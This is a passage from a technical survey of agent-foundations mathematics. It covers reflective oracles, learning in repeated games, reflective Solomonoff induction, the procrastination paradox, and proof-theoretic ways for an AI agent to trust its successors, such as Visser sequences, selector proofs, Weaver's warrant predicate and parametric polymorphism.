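The restricted oracle is still powerful. Each program in a chain can do a few steps of a long calculation and pass the intermediate result along in its query, so the calculation is limited more by memory than by total time. One query can also check whether any sequence of coin tosses would make a program return 1. If such a sequence exists among n tosses, the program returns 1 with a probability of at least 2^−n, so a threshold of half that is low enough to detect it.

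A commenter thought the proof that these oracles exist wasn't yet rigorous, but expected it to work. Even if it does, the search is impractical because there are more than 10³⁰ possible queries of up to 100 bits, and the answers to all of them may depend on one another.

### Learning to play against unknown opponents

The agents described so far know the game and one another's programs. Agents that have to learn these things need suitable prior beliefs. In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players who repeat a known game and update their beliefs about one another by Bayes' rule. They proved that if each player's prior gives positive probability, a "grain of truth", to the strategies the others really use, play approaches a Nash equilibrium.

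The condition is hard to meet because the other players choose best responses to their own beliefs. The grain of truth problem is to find a large class of strategies that includes the best responses of players who are uncertain which strategies in the class they face.

One small class of strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma contains the best response to any mixture of its members. Each strategy cooperates until a chosen round, or until the other player defects, and defects from then on. One of them never defects first. If we add tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move, the best response may fall outside the class. Similarly, a best response to a mixture of all computable strategies need not be computable.

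Leike and colleagues' solution is the class of all strategies that a program can follow using one fixed reflective oracle. The class includes every computable strategy and the best responses to mixtures of its own members, because a program with the oracle can estimate the value of each action to any precision. Estimates alone can't settle an exact tie, but a single query like the one about E always produces an action, and either action is optimal in a tie.

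Wyeth and colleagues, two of whom co-wrote the 2016 paper, proved that Kalai and Lehrer's result applies to Bayesian players with beliefs over this class. In any computable repeated game whose payoffs they know, their play eventually comes close to an approximate Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain more than a small amount by changing strategy. In matching pennies, players who care almost entirely about the current round end up choosing heads about half the time. This is surprising because a Bayesian player always has a deterministic strategy that it expects to do just as well.

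John Nachbar's theorem, one of the earlier theorems that had seemed to rule out such a result, does not apply to the oracle's class. It assumes that for every random strategy in a class, the class also contains a deterministic strategy that takes only actions the random strategy would take with at least some fixed probability. The oracle's class contains a strategy with no such counterpart. In round t, it asks the oracle what the t-th program on a list of all programs is more likely to do, and does the opposite. Every deterministic strategy in the class is on that list, and in the round that matches its position, it takes an action that the strategy doing the opposite would never take in that round.

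Dean Foster and Peyton Young showed that matching-pennies players fail to learn to predict each other if we first add a small random amount to their payoffs. Rational players choose at random only when two actions are exactly tied, and the random amounts give exact ties probability zero. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their class is countable, so payoffs can't vary by arbitrary real numbers, and that the oracle can create ties through the probabilities it gives to programs that never stop. The reply is sound for their model, but a real agent, with rounded numbers and noisy payoffs, couldn't count on exact ties.

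Bayesian players can also fail if they don't know the game. In an example by Leike and colleagues, two players don't realise they are playing matching pennies. The first repeats heads, heads, tails and wins two thirds of the rounds, while the second always chooses heads and wins the rest. Either could do better, but each has a prior under which any departure from its routine will very probably bring zero reward forever, so neither experiments or learns that it is wrong.

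Thompson sampling avoids this problem. The agent picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by its current beliefs, follows the best strategy for that hypothesis for a while, and then picks again. Leike and colleagues proved that if all players do this in an unknown computable game, the probability that each is playing close to a best response approaches 1. The strategies are limit computable, and the players needn't know at the start that they have opponents.

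The guarantee is weaker than it may sound, because it compares an agent only with the best it could do from its present position. An agent that has permanently ruined its prospects while exploring still counts as playing a best response.

### A predictor in its own class

Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction, combines the forecasts of all programs and gives more weight to shorter programs. The combined forecasts are only limit computable, so a program can't use them to construct further hypotheses. Adding an ordinary deterministic oracle that can compute these forecasts doesn't solve the problem, because the programs that use the oracle form a larger class, and the oracle can't compute the combined forecasts of that class.

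With a reflective oracle, the combined predictor belongs to the class it combines. In *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, Kusum (2026) measures its performance by log loss, which is 0 for a bit the predictor gave a probability of 100%, 1 for a bit it gave 50%, and higher for a bit it gave less. The predictor is optimal within its own class in the sense that, over any sequence, its total loss exceeds that of any rival in the class by at most the length in bits of the rival's shortest description.

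Kusum uses this to show that the predictor can learn partial patterns. Suppose every even-numbered bit repeats the one before it, while the odd-numbered bits follow no computable rule. Ordinary Solomonoff induction can fail to learn this pattern if an adversary chooses the odd bits using the predictor's forecasts, although a normalised version does learn it.

To prove that the reflective predictor succeeds, Kusum constructs a rival that follows the rule on even bits and copies the predictor's forecasts on odd ones. The rival is in the class because a program with the oracle can compute those forecasts. The two have the same loss on odd bits, and the rival has none on even bits, so if the rival's description takes 100 bits, the predictor's total loss on even bits is at most 100, however long the sequence. The predictor can therefore give the correct even bit a probability of 50% or less at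 most 100 times, and its forecasts for even bits approach certainty.

The same method works for rules that give only a range, such as "the next bit is 1 with a probability between 60% and 80%". If the rule is correct, the forecasts almost surely approach the range. An agent could therefore learn one regularity in another agent's behaviour without modelling the rest.

Kusum also constructs a predictor that is equally good, up to a constant factor, and whose forecasts can be used to recover every hypothesis in the class. The predictor stores the hypotheses in its forecasts for particular histories, such as a long run of 1s followed by a 0, and changes at most one forecast along any sequence.

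The combined forecasts still depend partly on the arbitrary probabilities that the oracle gives to programs that never stop. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) proposes a reflective universal inductor that removes this dependence. It is a single predictor, ρ, combining programs weighted by a prior such as Solomonoff's. The programs may consult an oracle that answers only whether ρ, after a given history, gives the next bit a probability above p. A program that gets stuck and stops producing bits contributes nothing more to ρ.

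Meulemans and colleagues prove that each suitable prior has at least one such predictor, and possibly more. They acknowledge that the change makes little difference to prediction in computable environments, where both kinds of predictor converge to the truth.

The new approach also has drawbacks. All the agents must share one prior, whereas a reflective oracle can serve agents with different priors. Before producing each bit, a program must also set a limit on how many times it will consult the oracle, so an agent can plan any fixed number of steps ahead but not over an infinite future.

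The existence proof needs this limit. Without it, a program could repeat a question until the oracle answered 1. The program would be certain to stop if the oracle had even a tiny probability of answering 1, but would never stop if that probability was 0. An arbitrarily small change in the oracle could then change the program's chance of stopping from 0 to 1, and fixed-point arguments don't work with such jumps.

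These agents predict their own actions as well as their surroundings, and they treat each possible action as evidence about what similar agents will do. In the prisoner's dilemma above, suppose an agent thinks its opponent will make the same choice with probability q. It expects 2q dollars from cooperating and 3 − 2q from defecting, so it cooperates if q is above 75%. Two copies that recognise their similarity can therefore earn $2 each, whereas the 2015 agents would earn $1 each.

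Meulemans and colleagues prove that such agents come to act almost optimally by their own beliefs if they plan further ahead and more accurately as time passes. But these beliefs can stay wrong about actions the agents never try. Two copies that mistakenly expect to act differently could keep defecting and never find out that they would have cooperated together.

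## Agents that trust their successors and never act

Suppose an agent's only goal is that a certain button gets pressed, no matter when. At each step it can press the button or wait, and if it waits, it faces the same choice at the next step. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) describes how such an agent might reason. If it waits, then at the next step it will either press the button or have a proof that the button will get pressed even if it waits again. An agent that trusts its own later proofs concludes that the button gets pressed either way, so it waits. The same reasoning works at every later step, so the button never gets pressed, a result known as the procrastination paradox.

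An agent that reasons in Peano arithmetic (PA) or standard set theory does press the button. Because of the Löbian obstacle, it can't prove that its later proofs will be right, so it can't justify waiting. Any way around the obstacle must therefore avoid bringing back the paradox.

### An endless chain of trust

On the ladder of theories over PA, every sequence of successors is finite. Albert Visser found an infinite sequence of consistent theories T₀, T₁, T₂, … in which each theory proves every instance of the soundness schema for the next. A program can list the theories in this sequence.

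Łełyk and Walsh's *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies* (2025) gives a version of the construction. Roughly, Tₙ is PA plus the soundness schema for Tₙ₊₁, unless some number up to n codes a proof of a contradiction in set theory, in which case Tₙ is just PA. If set theory is consistent, the exception never applies, so every theory in the sequence includes the soundness schema for the next.

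The exception is there to make the theories consistent. If set theory contained a contradiction, the sequence would reach plain PA after finitely many steps, and T₀ would be an ordinary finite ladder, which set theory can prove consistent. So set theory proves that if T₀ is inconsistent, then set theory is consistent. If T₀ really were inconsistent, set theory could prove that it is, and would then prove its own consistency, which no consistent theory of this kind can do.

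But Marcello Herreshoff, Benja Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong proved that no theory in such a sequence is true of the ordinary numbers. A sharper theorem by Fedor Pakhomov and James Walsh, which Łełyk and Walsh extend, implies this result. Call a theory 2-consistent if we can add to it any true sentence of the form "for every x there is a y such that…", where a program can check the last part, without creating a contradiction. Every true theory is 2-consistent. Let D be the claim that there is a computable sequence of theories extending PA in which the first is 2-consistent and each proves that the next is. The proof reasons in PA + D:

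1. Take a sequence T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on of the kind D describes. Let E be the statement that, from T₁ onwards, each theory extends PA and proves that the next is 2-consistent.
2. E is true, and it has the form "for every theory there is a proof". T₀ is 2-consistent, so T₀ + E is consistent.
3. T₀ proves that T₁ is 2-consistent. Together with E, this gives a sequence starting at T₁, so T₀ + E proves D.
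4. T₀ extends PA, so PA + D is consistent.

PA + D therefore proves its own consistency, so by Gödel's second theorem it is inconsistent, and D is false. If any theory in Visser's sequence were true of the ordinary numbers, all the later ones would be too, because each theory proves everything the next one proves. The sequence from that point on would then make D true, so no theory in the sequence is true of the ordinary numbers.

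A limit-computable sequence of theories doesn't help an agent much, because an agent that builds a successor needs a program that generates the next theory's axioms. Łełyk and Walsh show that such a sequence can exist as a table of axioms, but not if it must include such a program at each stage.

### A button pressed at an infinite time

A consistent theory always has a model, but a model of PA may contain "numbers" other than 0, 1, 2 and so on. We can add to PA a new name c and the axioms c > 0, c > 1, c > 2 and so on. A proof uses only finitely many axioms, and any finitely many of the new axioms hold if c is a large enough ordinary number, so no contradiction follows. The enlarged theory therefore has a model, in which all of PA's axioms hold and c is larger than every ordinary number. Models with such extra numbers are called nonstandard.

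Visser's theories have only nonstandard models. T₀ proves that set theory is inconsistent, because adding the claim that set theory is consistent would let T₀ describe an endless chain of trust, which an argument like the one above rules out. Yet for each particular number, T₀ also proves that the number does not code a contradiction. So in a model of T₀, the number N that codes the supposed contradiction must be infinitely large. Arbital's *Proof of Löb's theorem* describes a "proof" with such a code as having infinitely many steps.

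Inside the model, the chain of trust ends at N, where the agent reasons in plain PA, has no grounds for trusting its successor, and presses the button. "Somebody presses the button" is therefore true in the model, but the press comes infinitely late. Real agents act only at finite times, and they wait at every one of them.

Consistency is enough to stop a theory that extends PA from proving false claims that a finite calculation can settle, such as that the button gets pressed within a thousand steps. PA proves the correct result of every such calculation, so a theory that also proved a wrong one would be inconsistent. A consistent theory can still prove that the button gets pressed at *some* time even if it never is, because no finite calculation can refute that claim.

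### Trusting a successor about less

Fallenstein's *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent* uses the same device to build a weaker chain of true theories. Tₙ is PA plus the axiom that if n doesn't code a contradiction in set theory, then Tₙ₊₁ is consistent. For any particular n, PA can check the condition, so Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent.

A parent that has ruled out inconsistency in its successor's theory can trust the successor with goals such as "never destroy the world", provided a program can check whether the world still exists at a given time. Suppose the successor proves that an action never leads to destruction. If the action did lead to destruction at some time, the successor's theory could prove that too, by calculation, and would be inconsistent. Since the parent has ruled out inconsistency, it can accept the successor's proof.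 The line of agents can go on forever, and from some point on their theories all have the same strength by the usual ordinal measure. But the argument doesn't work for the goal "the button gets pressed at some time", so an agent with that goal can't justify waiting and presses the button at once.

Łełyk and Walsh also report a computable sequence of theories that supports more trust. Each theory is 1-consistent, so it never proves that a search succeeds when the search actually runs forever, and each proves that the next is 1-consistent. Agents using these theories can trust one another about the button without all of them waiting. Suppose agent n looks for a proof in Tₙ that a later agent will press, and presses the button itself if it finds none within a time limit. If nobody ever pressed, no theory in the sequence would prove that somebody does, so the first agent would find no proof and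 would press. Somebody therefore presses, but for any computable choice of time limits, at least one agent has to run out of time before it can prove that a later agent will press.

### The same failure with probabilities

Fallenstein and Soares note that almost the same paradox arises for the probabilistic truth predicate. Suppose the agent that presses the button loses 1% of what the press is worth. Let Bₙ be the claim that agent n or a later agent presses. The diagonal lemma lets us define a sequence of agents in which agent n presses exactly when Prob(Bₙ₊₁) is below 0.99. The agents all share one coherent probability assignment P that satisfies outer reflection, so they are certain of every true strict bound on their own probabilities.

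1. Suppose P(Bₙ) is below 0.99 for some n. Bₙ₊₁ implies Bₙ, so P(Bₙ₊₁) is below 0.99 too.
2. By outer reflection, the agents are certain that Prob(Bₙ₊₁) is below 0.99, and so that agent n presses.
3. If agent n presses, Bₙ is true. So P(Bₙ) is 1, which contradicts the supposition.

P(Bₙ) is therefore at least 0.99 for every n. At every stage, the agent waits and thinks it at least 99% likely that somebody will press the button.

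Reflective oracles, which answer questions about the output probabilities of programs that consult them, allow the same outcome. For each agent i, define two programs:

- Aᵢ = 1 − O(Bᵢ₊₁, 1), which returns 1 if agent i presses the button.
- Bᵢ = protect(Aᵢ or Bᵢ₊₁), which returns 1 if agent i or a later agent presses.

Aᵢ queries the oracle on whether Bᵢ₊₁ returns 1 with probability above 1. No probability is above 1, but the oracle is required to answer 0 only when the probability is below 1. When it is exactly 1, the oracle may give either answer. So agent i has to press if there is any chance that nobody will press later, and otherwise it may press or not.

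If Bᵢ ran Aᵢ and then Bᵢ₊₁, it might never finish. "Protect" avoids this by asking the oracle for the binary digits of the probability that "Aᵢ or Bᵢ₊₁" returns 1. Before each digit, it tosses a fair coin. On heads it returns that digit, and on tails it moves on to the next. It therefore returns 1 with the right probability, after two tosses on average.

Every Bᵢ must return 1 with probability 1. If Bᵢ returned 1 with probability below 1, so would Bᵢ₊₁, and agent i would be certain to press, which would make Bᵢ certain to return 1 after all. But no particular agent has to press, because the oracle can answer 1 to every agent's query. Every Aᵢ then returns 0 while every Bᵢ returns 1. Each Bᵢ is consistent with Bᵢ₊₁, so the error never shows up.

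Some reflective oracles make an agent press, and we could also tell the agents to press whenever the two options are tied. This tie-breaking rule works only if pressing carries no penalty. If pressing reduces the payoff by 1%, each agent instead checks whether Bᵢ₊₁ returns 1 with probability above 0.99. The assignment in which nobody presses is still consistent, but the options are no longer tied, so the rule doesn't apply.

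### Theories of truth with the same fault

Logicians had met this pattern before in theories of truth. In 1985 Vann McGee proved that a theory of truth containing PA is omega-inconsistent if it meets four conditions:

- If it proves A, it also proves True(A).
- It proves that if "A → B" and A are both true, then B is true.
- It proves that a sentence and its negation are never both true.
- It proves that if every instance of a universal claim is true, the claim itself is true.

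The proof uses a sentence M that is equivalent to "at least one sentence in the list True(M), True(True(M)), and so on fails". Suppose M is false. Then every item on the list holds. Because the first item holds, M is true. Because each later item holds, the item before it is true, so every item on the list is true. By the last condition, "everything on the list holds" is then true as well. But that is equivalent to "not M", so M and its negation are both true, which the third condition forbids. The theory therefore proves M, and so proves that some item on the list fails. By the first condition, it also proves True(M), True(True(M)) and every other item on the list.

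This need not lead to false theorems about numbers. Harvey Friedman and Michael Sheard published a theory in 1987 that meets all four conditions and whose theorems about numbers alone are all true. Visser's theories are worse in this respect, because "set theory is inconsistent" is a claim about numbers.

Weakening the logic doesn't remove the fault either. In Jan Łukasiewicz's infinitely valued logic, a sentence can have any degree of truth from 0 to 1, and the liar sentence gets 1/2. Petr Hájek, Jeff Paris and John Shepherdson showed in 2000 that PA can consistently have a truth predicate in this logic that obeys the T-schema for every sentence, but that the resulting theory can't be true of the ordinary whole numbers. The obstacle is a sentence that amounts to "some whole-number multiple of my shortfall from complete truth is at least 1". If its degree of truth were 0.99, the shortfall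 would be 0.01, and a hundred times that is 1, so the sentence would be completely true. The same goes for any other degree below 1. If the sentence were completely true, the shortfall would be 0 and no multiple would reach 1, so it would be completely false. Avoiding this contradiction takes an infinitely large multiplier, which the ordinary numbers don't include. Adding the general axiom that truth respects "not", "and" and the other connectives makes the theory inconsistent.

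The closest parallel to the button is Stephen Yablo's list, in which each sentence states that all the later ones are false. Suppose pressing is costly and each agent knows exactly what the others will do, so that an agent presses if and only if no later agent will. If agent 5 pressed, nobody after it would, but then agent 6 would have to press, because nobody after agent 6 would. If nobody pressed, every agent would have to press. No pattern of behaviour fits the rule, so perfect foresight would not help the agents. *Yablo's Paradox and ω-Inconsistency*, by Jeffrey Ketland, analyses the list as ω-inconsistent. Any finite number of the conditions can hold together, so the whole list is consistent, but only nonstandard models satisfy it, and in those the one true sentence can sit at an infinitely large position.

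### Changing the goal or the horizon

One reply is that a sensible agent cares less about late results than early ones. If pressing the button is free and earns $1 now, 90 cents at the next step, 81 cents at the step after that, and so on, then waiting is worth at most 90 cents. The agent therefore presses at once.

Discounting also helps agents that rely on proofs. If a program can compute the rewards, the total still to come after any number of steps has a known limit, which shrinks towards zero as the steps increase. Fallenstein and Soares use this to turn "this action is at least as good as the default" into a claim that infinitely many finite calculations all come out right. This claim has the same form as "never destroy the world", so Fallenstein's true theories let an agent approve an endless line of successors.

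Requiring the utility function to be continuous changes the agent's goals. At a discount of 1% a year, events after the first thousand years carry about 0.004% of the total weight. Any other utility function that is continuous in the required sense must also give almost no weight to sufficiently late events. An agent with such a goal would give up nearly all of the distant future for a small gain today, which few people would want from a system meant to protect a civilization indefinitely.

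Another remedy is to put the agents in an order that can't descend forever, like the hierarchy of theories over PA. An agent at the bottom can't justify leaving the button to a successor, so some agent presses it, though perhaps only the last one in line. The drawback is that no agent in the hierarchy can approve another as strong as itself.

Some people find the paradox hard to take seriously, because many methods of reasoning fail when there are infinitely many steps and the real world may not have that many. Fallenstein and Soares answer that the informal argument depends only on an agent's trust in its successor, not on the details of a formal system. The objection is partly right, since an agent that reasons in a merely consistent theory can't be wrong about whether something will happen by a known deadline. But a finite world doesn't make open-ended promises safe. An agent that reasoned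 in Visser's T₀ could prove that a search for a contradiction in set theory will succeed, switch off a reactor's alarm until it does, and the alarm would stay off. To rely on consistency alone, the agent would have to insist on a fixed limit, such as ten minutes.

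## Proving trust one case at a time

An agent can also limit the length of the proofs it relies on. Peano arithmetic (PA) can't prove that it is consistent, but for each number n it can prove Con(n), the statement that no proof of 0 = 1 has n characters or fewer. The obvious method is to check every string up to that length. Even with an alphabet of two symbols, there are about 10³⁰ strings of 100 characters, so a proof that checked them all would be far too long to use.

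### Ruling out short contradictions

Much shorter proofs exist. Pudlák showed that a polynomial number of characters, such as n³, is enough to prove Con(n) in PA. Harvey Friedman showed that the proof needs at least n^ε characters, for some fixed ε above 0, according to Pudlák's *Incompleteness in the finite domain* (2016). Some other theories have finitely many axioms and a rule that lets a proof name an object once it has shown that one exists. For some of these, the shortest proof is between n/(log n)² and n characters long, apart from constant factors.

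The lower bound comes from a finite version of Gödel's argument. The diagonal lemma gives a sentence D equivalent to "D has no proof of n characters or fewer". If D had such a proof, PA could refute D by checking the proof, and PA would be inconsistent. So D is true, and all its proofs are longer than n characters. D can be derived from a finite consistency statement in a short argument, so that statement can't have a very short proof either.

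*On Formally Undecidable Propositions of Nondeterministic Complexity and Related Classes* (2026) points out that Gödel's second theorem follows. If PA proved its own consistency, we could substitute any n into the general statement and get a proof of Con(n) whose length grows only with the number of digits in n.

The successor problem is easier when an agent has a proof budget, a fixed limit on the length of the proofs it searches. Proofs of at most n characters can use only finitely many of PA's axioms, and PA can prove the soundness schema for any finite set of its axioms. So a parent can prove that for every action a, if Good(a) has a proof of at most n characters, then a is good. It can then approve a successor with this budget without seeing any of the successor's proofs. Löb's theorem doesn't rule this out because it concerns proofs of unlimited length.

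The parent must justify this trust within its own limit on proof length. If it knows of even one bad action, its general claim implies a statement like Con(n), because a contradiction would let the successor prove that the bad action is good. If the successor searches proofs of up to a trillion characters, the parent's proof needs at least roughly 600 million characters by the sharper lower bound, ignoring the constant factor. The known bounds don't settle whether the parent's proof must be longer than the successor's proofs. If it must, the limit will shrink with each generation.

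An agent probably needs much longer proofs to trust a successor that uses a stronger theory. Pudlák conjectures that if a theory T proves that S is consistent, no polynomial in n limits the length of the shortest proofs in S that T has no contradiction of length n or less. A proof of this conjecture would imply that P ≠ NP. However, *Short Proofs for Slow Consistency* (2017) shows that PA has polynomial-length proofs of this kind for one stronger theory, PA plus its "slow consistency", a weakened consistency statement that PA can't prove.

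### A program that writes consistency proofs

Artemov removes the length limit and changes what counts as a proof of consistency. Real derivations are finite, but "for all x" in PA also covers the infinitely large numbers in nonstandard models. *Serial Properties, Selector Proofs, and the Provability of Consistency* (2024), Artemov's main paper on the subject, therefore treats consistency as an endless list of sentences: "0 does not code a proof of 0 = 1", "1 does not code a proof of 0 = 1", and so on. A selector proof of such a list has two parts:

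- The selector is a program that takes a number n and writes a PA proof of the nth sentence.
- The verifier is a single PA proof that the selector succeeds for every n.

Mathematicians often reason this way without saying so. To show that the product of two polynomials is a polynomial, they give a formula for the product's coefficients and a method of proving, for any two given polynomials, that the result is correct.

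The selector for consistency uses partial truth definitions. By Tarski's theorem, PA can't define truth for all its sentences, but it can for sentences of limited complexity, measured by how often "there is" and "for all" alternate. A calculation settles the simplest sentences. A sentence of the form "there is a y such that…" is true if some number makes the rest of it true, so each definition can build on the one before. Let Trₙ be the truth definition for complexity level n. Its liar sentence, equivalent to "Trₙ does not hold of this sentence", is slightly too complex for Trₙ to cover, so no contradiction follows.

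Given a number d that codes a derivation, the selector writes a PA proof along these lines:

1. Find a level n high enough to cover every formula in d.
2. Prove that Trₙ holds of every axiom used in d.
3. Prove that the rules of inference lead only from true formulas to true formulas, so Trₙ holds of every line.
4. Prove that Trₙ does not hold of 0 = 1, and conclude that d is not a proof of 0 = 1.

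If d doesn't code a derivation, a calculation is enough. These steps are mechanical, so PA can prove that the selector always succeeds.

In symbols, PA proves that for every x, □(x does not code a proof of 0 = 1). Getting the usual consistency statement from this would mean removing the box, which requires the soundness schema. The schema isn't needed for any particular number, because the selector's output can be checked directly in PA. Selector proofs therefore add no new theorems to PA.

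### What selector proofs can establish

As a selector's input grows, its proofs may need more and more of PA's axioms. Gadsby's lemma states that if all the proofs use the same finite set of axioms, PA can prove the general statement in the ordinary way, because it can prove that those axioms lead only to truths. In *Non-Compact Proofs*, Artemov (2025) concludes that Gödel's second theorem excludes only "compact" proofs of consistency, which use only a finite set of axioms. The selector above is not compact, because higher levels of truth require induction for more complex formulas.

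*Properties of Selector Proofs* (Gadsby, 2025) also shows that, for any property F that a program can check, PA has a selector proof of F(0), F(1), F(2) and so on exactly when PA can prove "if PA is consistent, then F holds of every number".

Suppose PA proves that each instance of F is provable. If F(k) were false, a calculation would refute it, and PA would be inconsistent because it also proves F(k). So PA proves that its consistency implies F for every number. Conversely, suppose PA proves this implication. If F(k) is true, a calculation proves it. If F(k) is false, PA is inconsistent and proves everything, including F(k).

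A selector proof in PA that another theory W is consistent establishes only that W is consistent if PA is. This can be useful to a parent considering a successor with a different theory, such as PA plus slow consistency. But PA has no selector proof of consistency for PA plus the ordinary statement that PA is consistent, as Taishi Kurahashi and Morgan Sinclaire independently noticed. Otherwise that stronger theory could prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second theorem forbids. Gadsby shows that a selector proof about another selector's proofs doesn't extend the range of theories that can be proved consistent this way.

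### A consistency proof for an inconsistent theory

The same test shows that the formal result requires little. A selector can first check whether x codes a proof of 0 = 1. If x doesn't, the selector writes out the calculation that shows this. If x does, the selector uses that proof and explosion to derive "x does not code a proof of 0 = 1".

In a 2019 mailing-list exchange, *Notes on "Artemov Consistency"*, the philosopher Riki Heck pointed out that a weak theory can prove that this method works even for PA plus the axiom 0 = 1. Artemov replied that Heck had analysed a technical notion that Artemov had already rejected as an account of consistency. Heck answered that Artemov's proposed proof was only an informal version of the same thing.

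Artemov's later papers exclude the trick by requiring a genuine mathematical argument behind the selector. *Uniformity of Consistency in Arithmetic and Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem* (Grobner, 2026) makes a similar requirement precise and extends the method to standard set theory. Grobner's selector must collect the axioms used in a derivation, prove them consistent, and conclude that the derivation doesn't end in 0 = 1.

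But PA plus 0 = 1 can meet this requirement too. It proves that its axiom 0 = 1 is true, and also that 0 = 1 is false, because PA already proves this. It can therefore prove that no derivation from its axioms ends in 0 = 1. The reason to believe PA is consistent is the informal argument that its axioms are true. Formalizing that argument is useful for showing which axioms the argument uses, but it gives no independent reason to trust them.

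Chow (2019), in *Forward: Provability of Consistency*, objected that logicians had long known such techniques and that Artemov had added no philosophical insight. The history partly supports this objection. Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness*, had used the argument from explosion to show that an agent can know every case is provable without being able to prove the general claim. Weaver found the argument in a 1962 paper by Solomon Feferman. But the distinction between compact and non-compact proofs seems to be a useful addition.

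### Proofs in hand and proofs to come

Artemov argues that selector proofs remove a supposed logical barrier to self-verifying AI, because a system can verify its "actual derivations". For an agent that already has a successor's proof, this is true but not much help, because any agent that uses PA could already check the proof line by line and accept the conclusion.

To approve a successor in advance, the parent has to prove that for every d and a, if d codes a proof of Good(a), then a is good. PA has a selector proof of the corresponding list, so the parent knows that each case is provable, but it can't conclude that each case is true. The Löbian obstacle therefore remains for proofs the parent hasn't seen.

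We could change the parent's rule so that a selector proof is enough. If PA is sound, this is safe, and it gains the parent one generation, because the parent can approve a successor that requires ordinary proofs. A successor with the same relaxed rule is harder to approve, because it may act on a proof that Good(a) is provable. The parent would then need a selector proof of every case of "if d codes a proof that A is provable, then A". Gadsby shows that PA has no such selector proof, even when A is always 0 = 1. This is the limit that Kurahashi and Sinclaire noticed, since a proof that 0 = 1 is provable would amount to a contradiction in PA plus its consistency statement.

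### Acting on warranted claims

Weaver tries to relax the rule more systematically. The motivating problem arises even without a successor that acts. Suppose an agent may launch a spaceship only after proving that the ship won't explode, and a reliable assistant reports finding a proof. The agent knows that the proof exists but still has to check every line before launching.

We could let the agent act on "A is provable" whenever it could act on A. But it might prove only that A is either true or provable, without knowing which. It still couldn't launch, even though either would be enough.

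Weaver adds a predicate, Warranted(A), meaning that there is a perfect rational justification for asserting A. The agent may assume A → Warranted(A), but not the converse. Warrant also distributes over "and", "or" and "for all", so if every instance of a general claim is warranted, the claim is warranted too. The proposal weakens the logic only for reasoning about warrant, which is intuitionistic, while arithmetic stays classical.

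The change matters for the liar sentence L, here equivalent to "L is not warranted". If L held, it would be warranted, which contradicts L, so the system proves ¬L. With excluded middle, it could also prove that L is warranted, and since ¬L is warranted too, the contradiction 0 = 1 would be warranted. Intuitionistic logic blocks the proof that L is warranted.

The system can prove a single sentence stating that all its theorems are warranted. One axiom states that the main axioms are warranted, and the system derives that this axiom is warranted too. Modus ponens preserves warrant, so by induction every line of every proof is warranted. Löb's theorem doesn't apply, because the system can't generally infer A from Warranted(A).

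Weaver then lets the agent act on Warranted(A) whenever it could act on A. If the assistant has proved that the spaceship is safe, the claim is warranted and the agent can launch. If the claim is either true or provable, it is warranted.

The rule is safe if the underlying arithmetic is sound, because the system then never proves that a false arithmetical sentence is warranted. Consistency isn't enough. If we start from PA plus the false axiom that PA is inconsistent, the system proves that 0 = 1 is warranted, and the agent could justify anything.

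Successors that act are harder to approve. In Muehlhauser's interview *Nik Weaver on Paradoxes of Rational Agency*, Weaver describes a parent that accepts nine nested warrants (it is warranted that it is warranted, and so on) for the claim that the spaceship is safe. The parent can approve a successor that requires eight, because the successor's proof supplies the ninth. That successor can approve one that requires seven, and so on, so the line ends after a few generations.

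Weaver can make the line endless by starting with an unspecified number κ of warrants, larger than every ordinary number. All the agents then have equally strong theories, but their standards of proof refer to a nonstandard number. Alternatively, the second agent could prove theorems but never act, which turns it back into an assistant.

### Safe for an unspecified number of steps

In the interview, Weaver prefers parametric polymorphism, an idea of Benja Fallenstein's that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff included in their 2013 paper. It also uses an unspecified number κ, but κ can be any ordinary whole number, including 0. The agents all use a theory T_κ, which adds this principle to PA:

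if κ > 0 and T_κ proves φ(κ), then φ(κ − 1) holds.

Suppose each agent must prove that its action keeps a reactor safe for the next κ steps. A parent acting at step 0 must prove safety up to step κ. Its successor starts at step 1 and will act only after proving safety up to step 1 + κ. When κ is positive, the parent can trust this proof with κ − 1 in place of κ, which gives the safety it needs, up to step 1 + (κ − 1) = κ. Each agent can therefore approve another that uses the same theory and rule.

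The theory avoids Löb's theorem because it can't prove that κ is positive. If κ is 0, the new principle is trivially true, so T_κ has a model in the ordinary numbers. If T_κ has such a model when κ is n, everything it proves is true in that model, so the principle also holds when κ is n + 1. By induction, κ can have any whole-number value. A proof of safety for κ steps therefore guarantees safety for any number of steps. Unlike Visser's infinite sequence of theories, T_κ proves no false statements about ordinary arithmetic.

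The designer can draw this conclusion, but the agent can't. If the parent knows about a successor's behaviour only through this principle, it can prove that the reactor is safe for κ steps but not for ten, because it can't prove that κ is at least ten. It's also unclear how such an agent should weigh a loss today against a gain a hundred steps later. The method suits a goal such as never damaging the reactor. It also prevents an agent from procrastinating by leaving a button for a successor to press at some unspecified time.

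### Arithmetic without multiplication

The remaining approach weakens the arithmetic until the theory can prove its own consistency. In *About the Chasm Separating the Goals of Hilbert's Consistency Program* (2018), Willard reviews 25 years of work on such theories. Their central device is an axiom stating that 0 = 1 cannot be proved from the theory's axioms, including this one. Adding such an axiom to PA produces an inconsistent theory, called BAD.

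Willard's theories escape Gödel's argument because they can't prove that large enough numbers exist. The argument takes a proof and constructs a longer proof about it, which needs a much larger code. Doubling a number adds one binary digit, whereas squaring it roughly doubles the number of digits. A theory that can prove every two numbers have a sum, but not that they have a product, may be unable to prove that the larger code exists. It can still express multiplication as a relation, "x times y is z", and prove versions of all PA's theorems of the form "for all numbers, this check succeeds".

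The theory's method of proof also has to be weaker. Willard's theories with addition use semantic tableaux, which prove a sentence by breaking its negation into parts until every case contains a contradiction. This method doesn't include modus ponens, so a proof can't establish a lemma once and reuse it. According to Pudlák, removing such shortcuts can lengthen a proof by more than any fixed number of repeated exponentials. An agent with a realistic limit on proof length could be unable to prove many of the theorems it can prove in principle.

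If we keep modus ponens, we have to give up even more. By a theorem that Robert Solovay developed from Pudlák's work, a theory of this kind that proves its own consistency can't prove that every number has a successor. This is awkward for an agent that numbers its future time steps.

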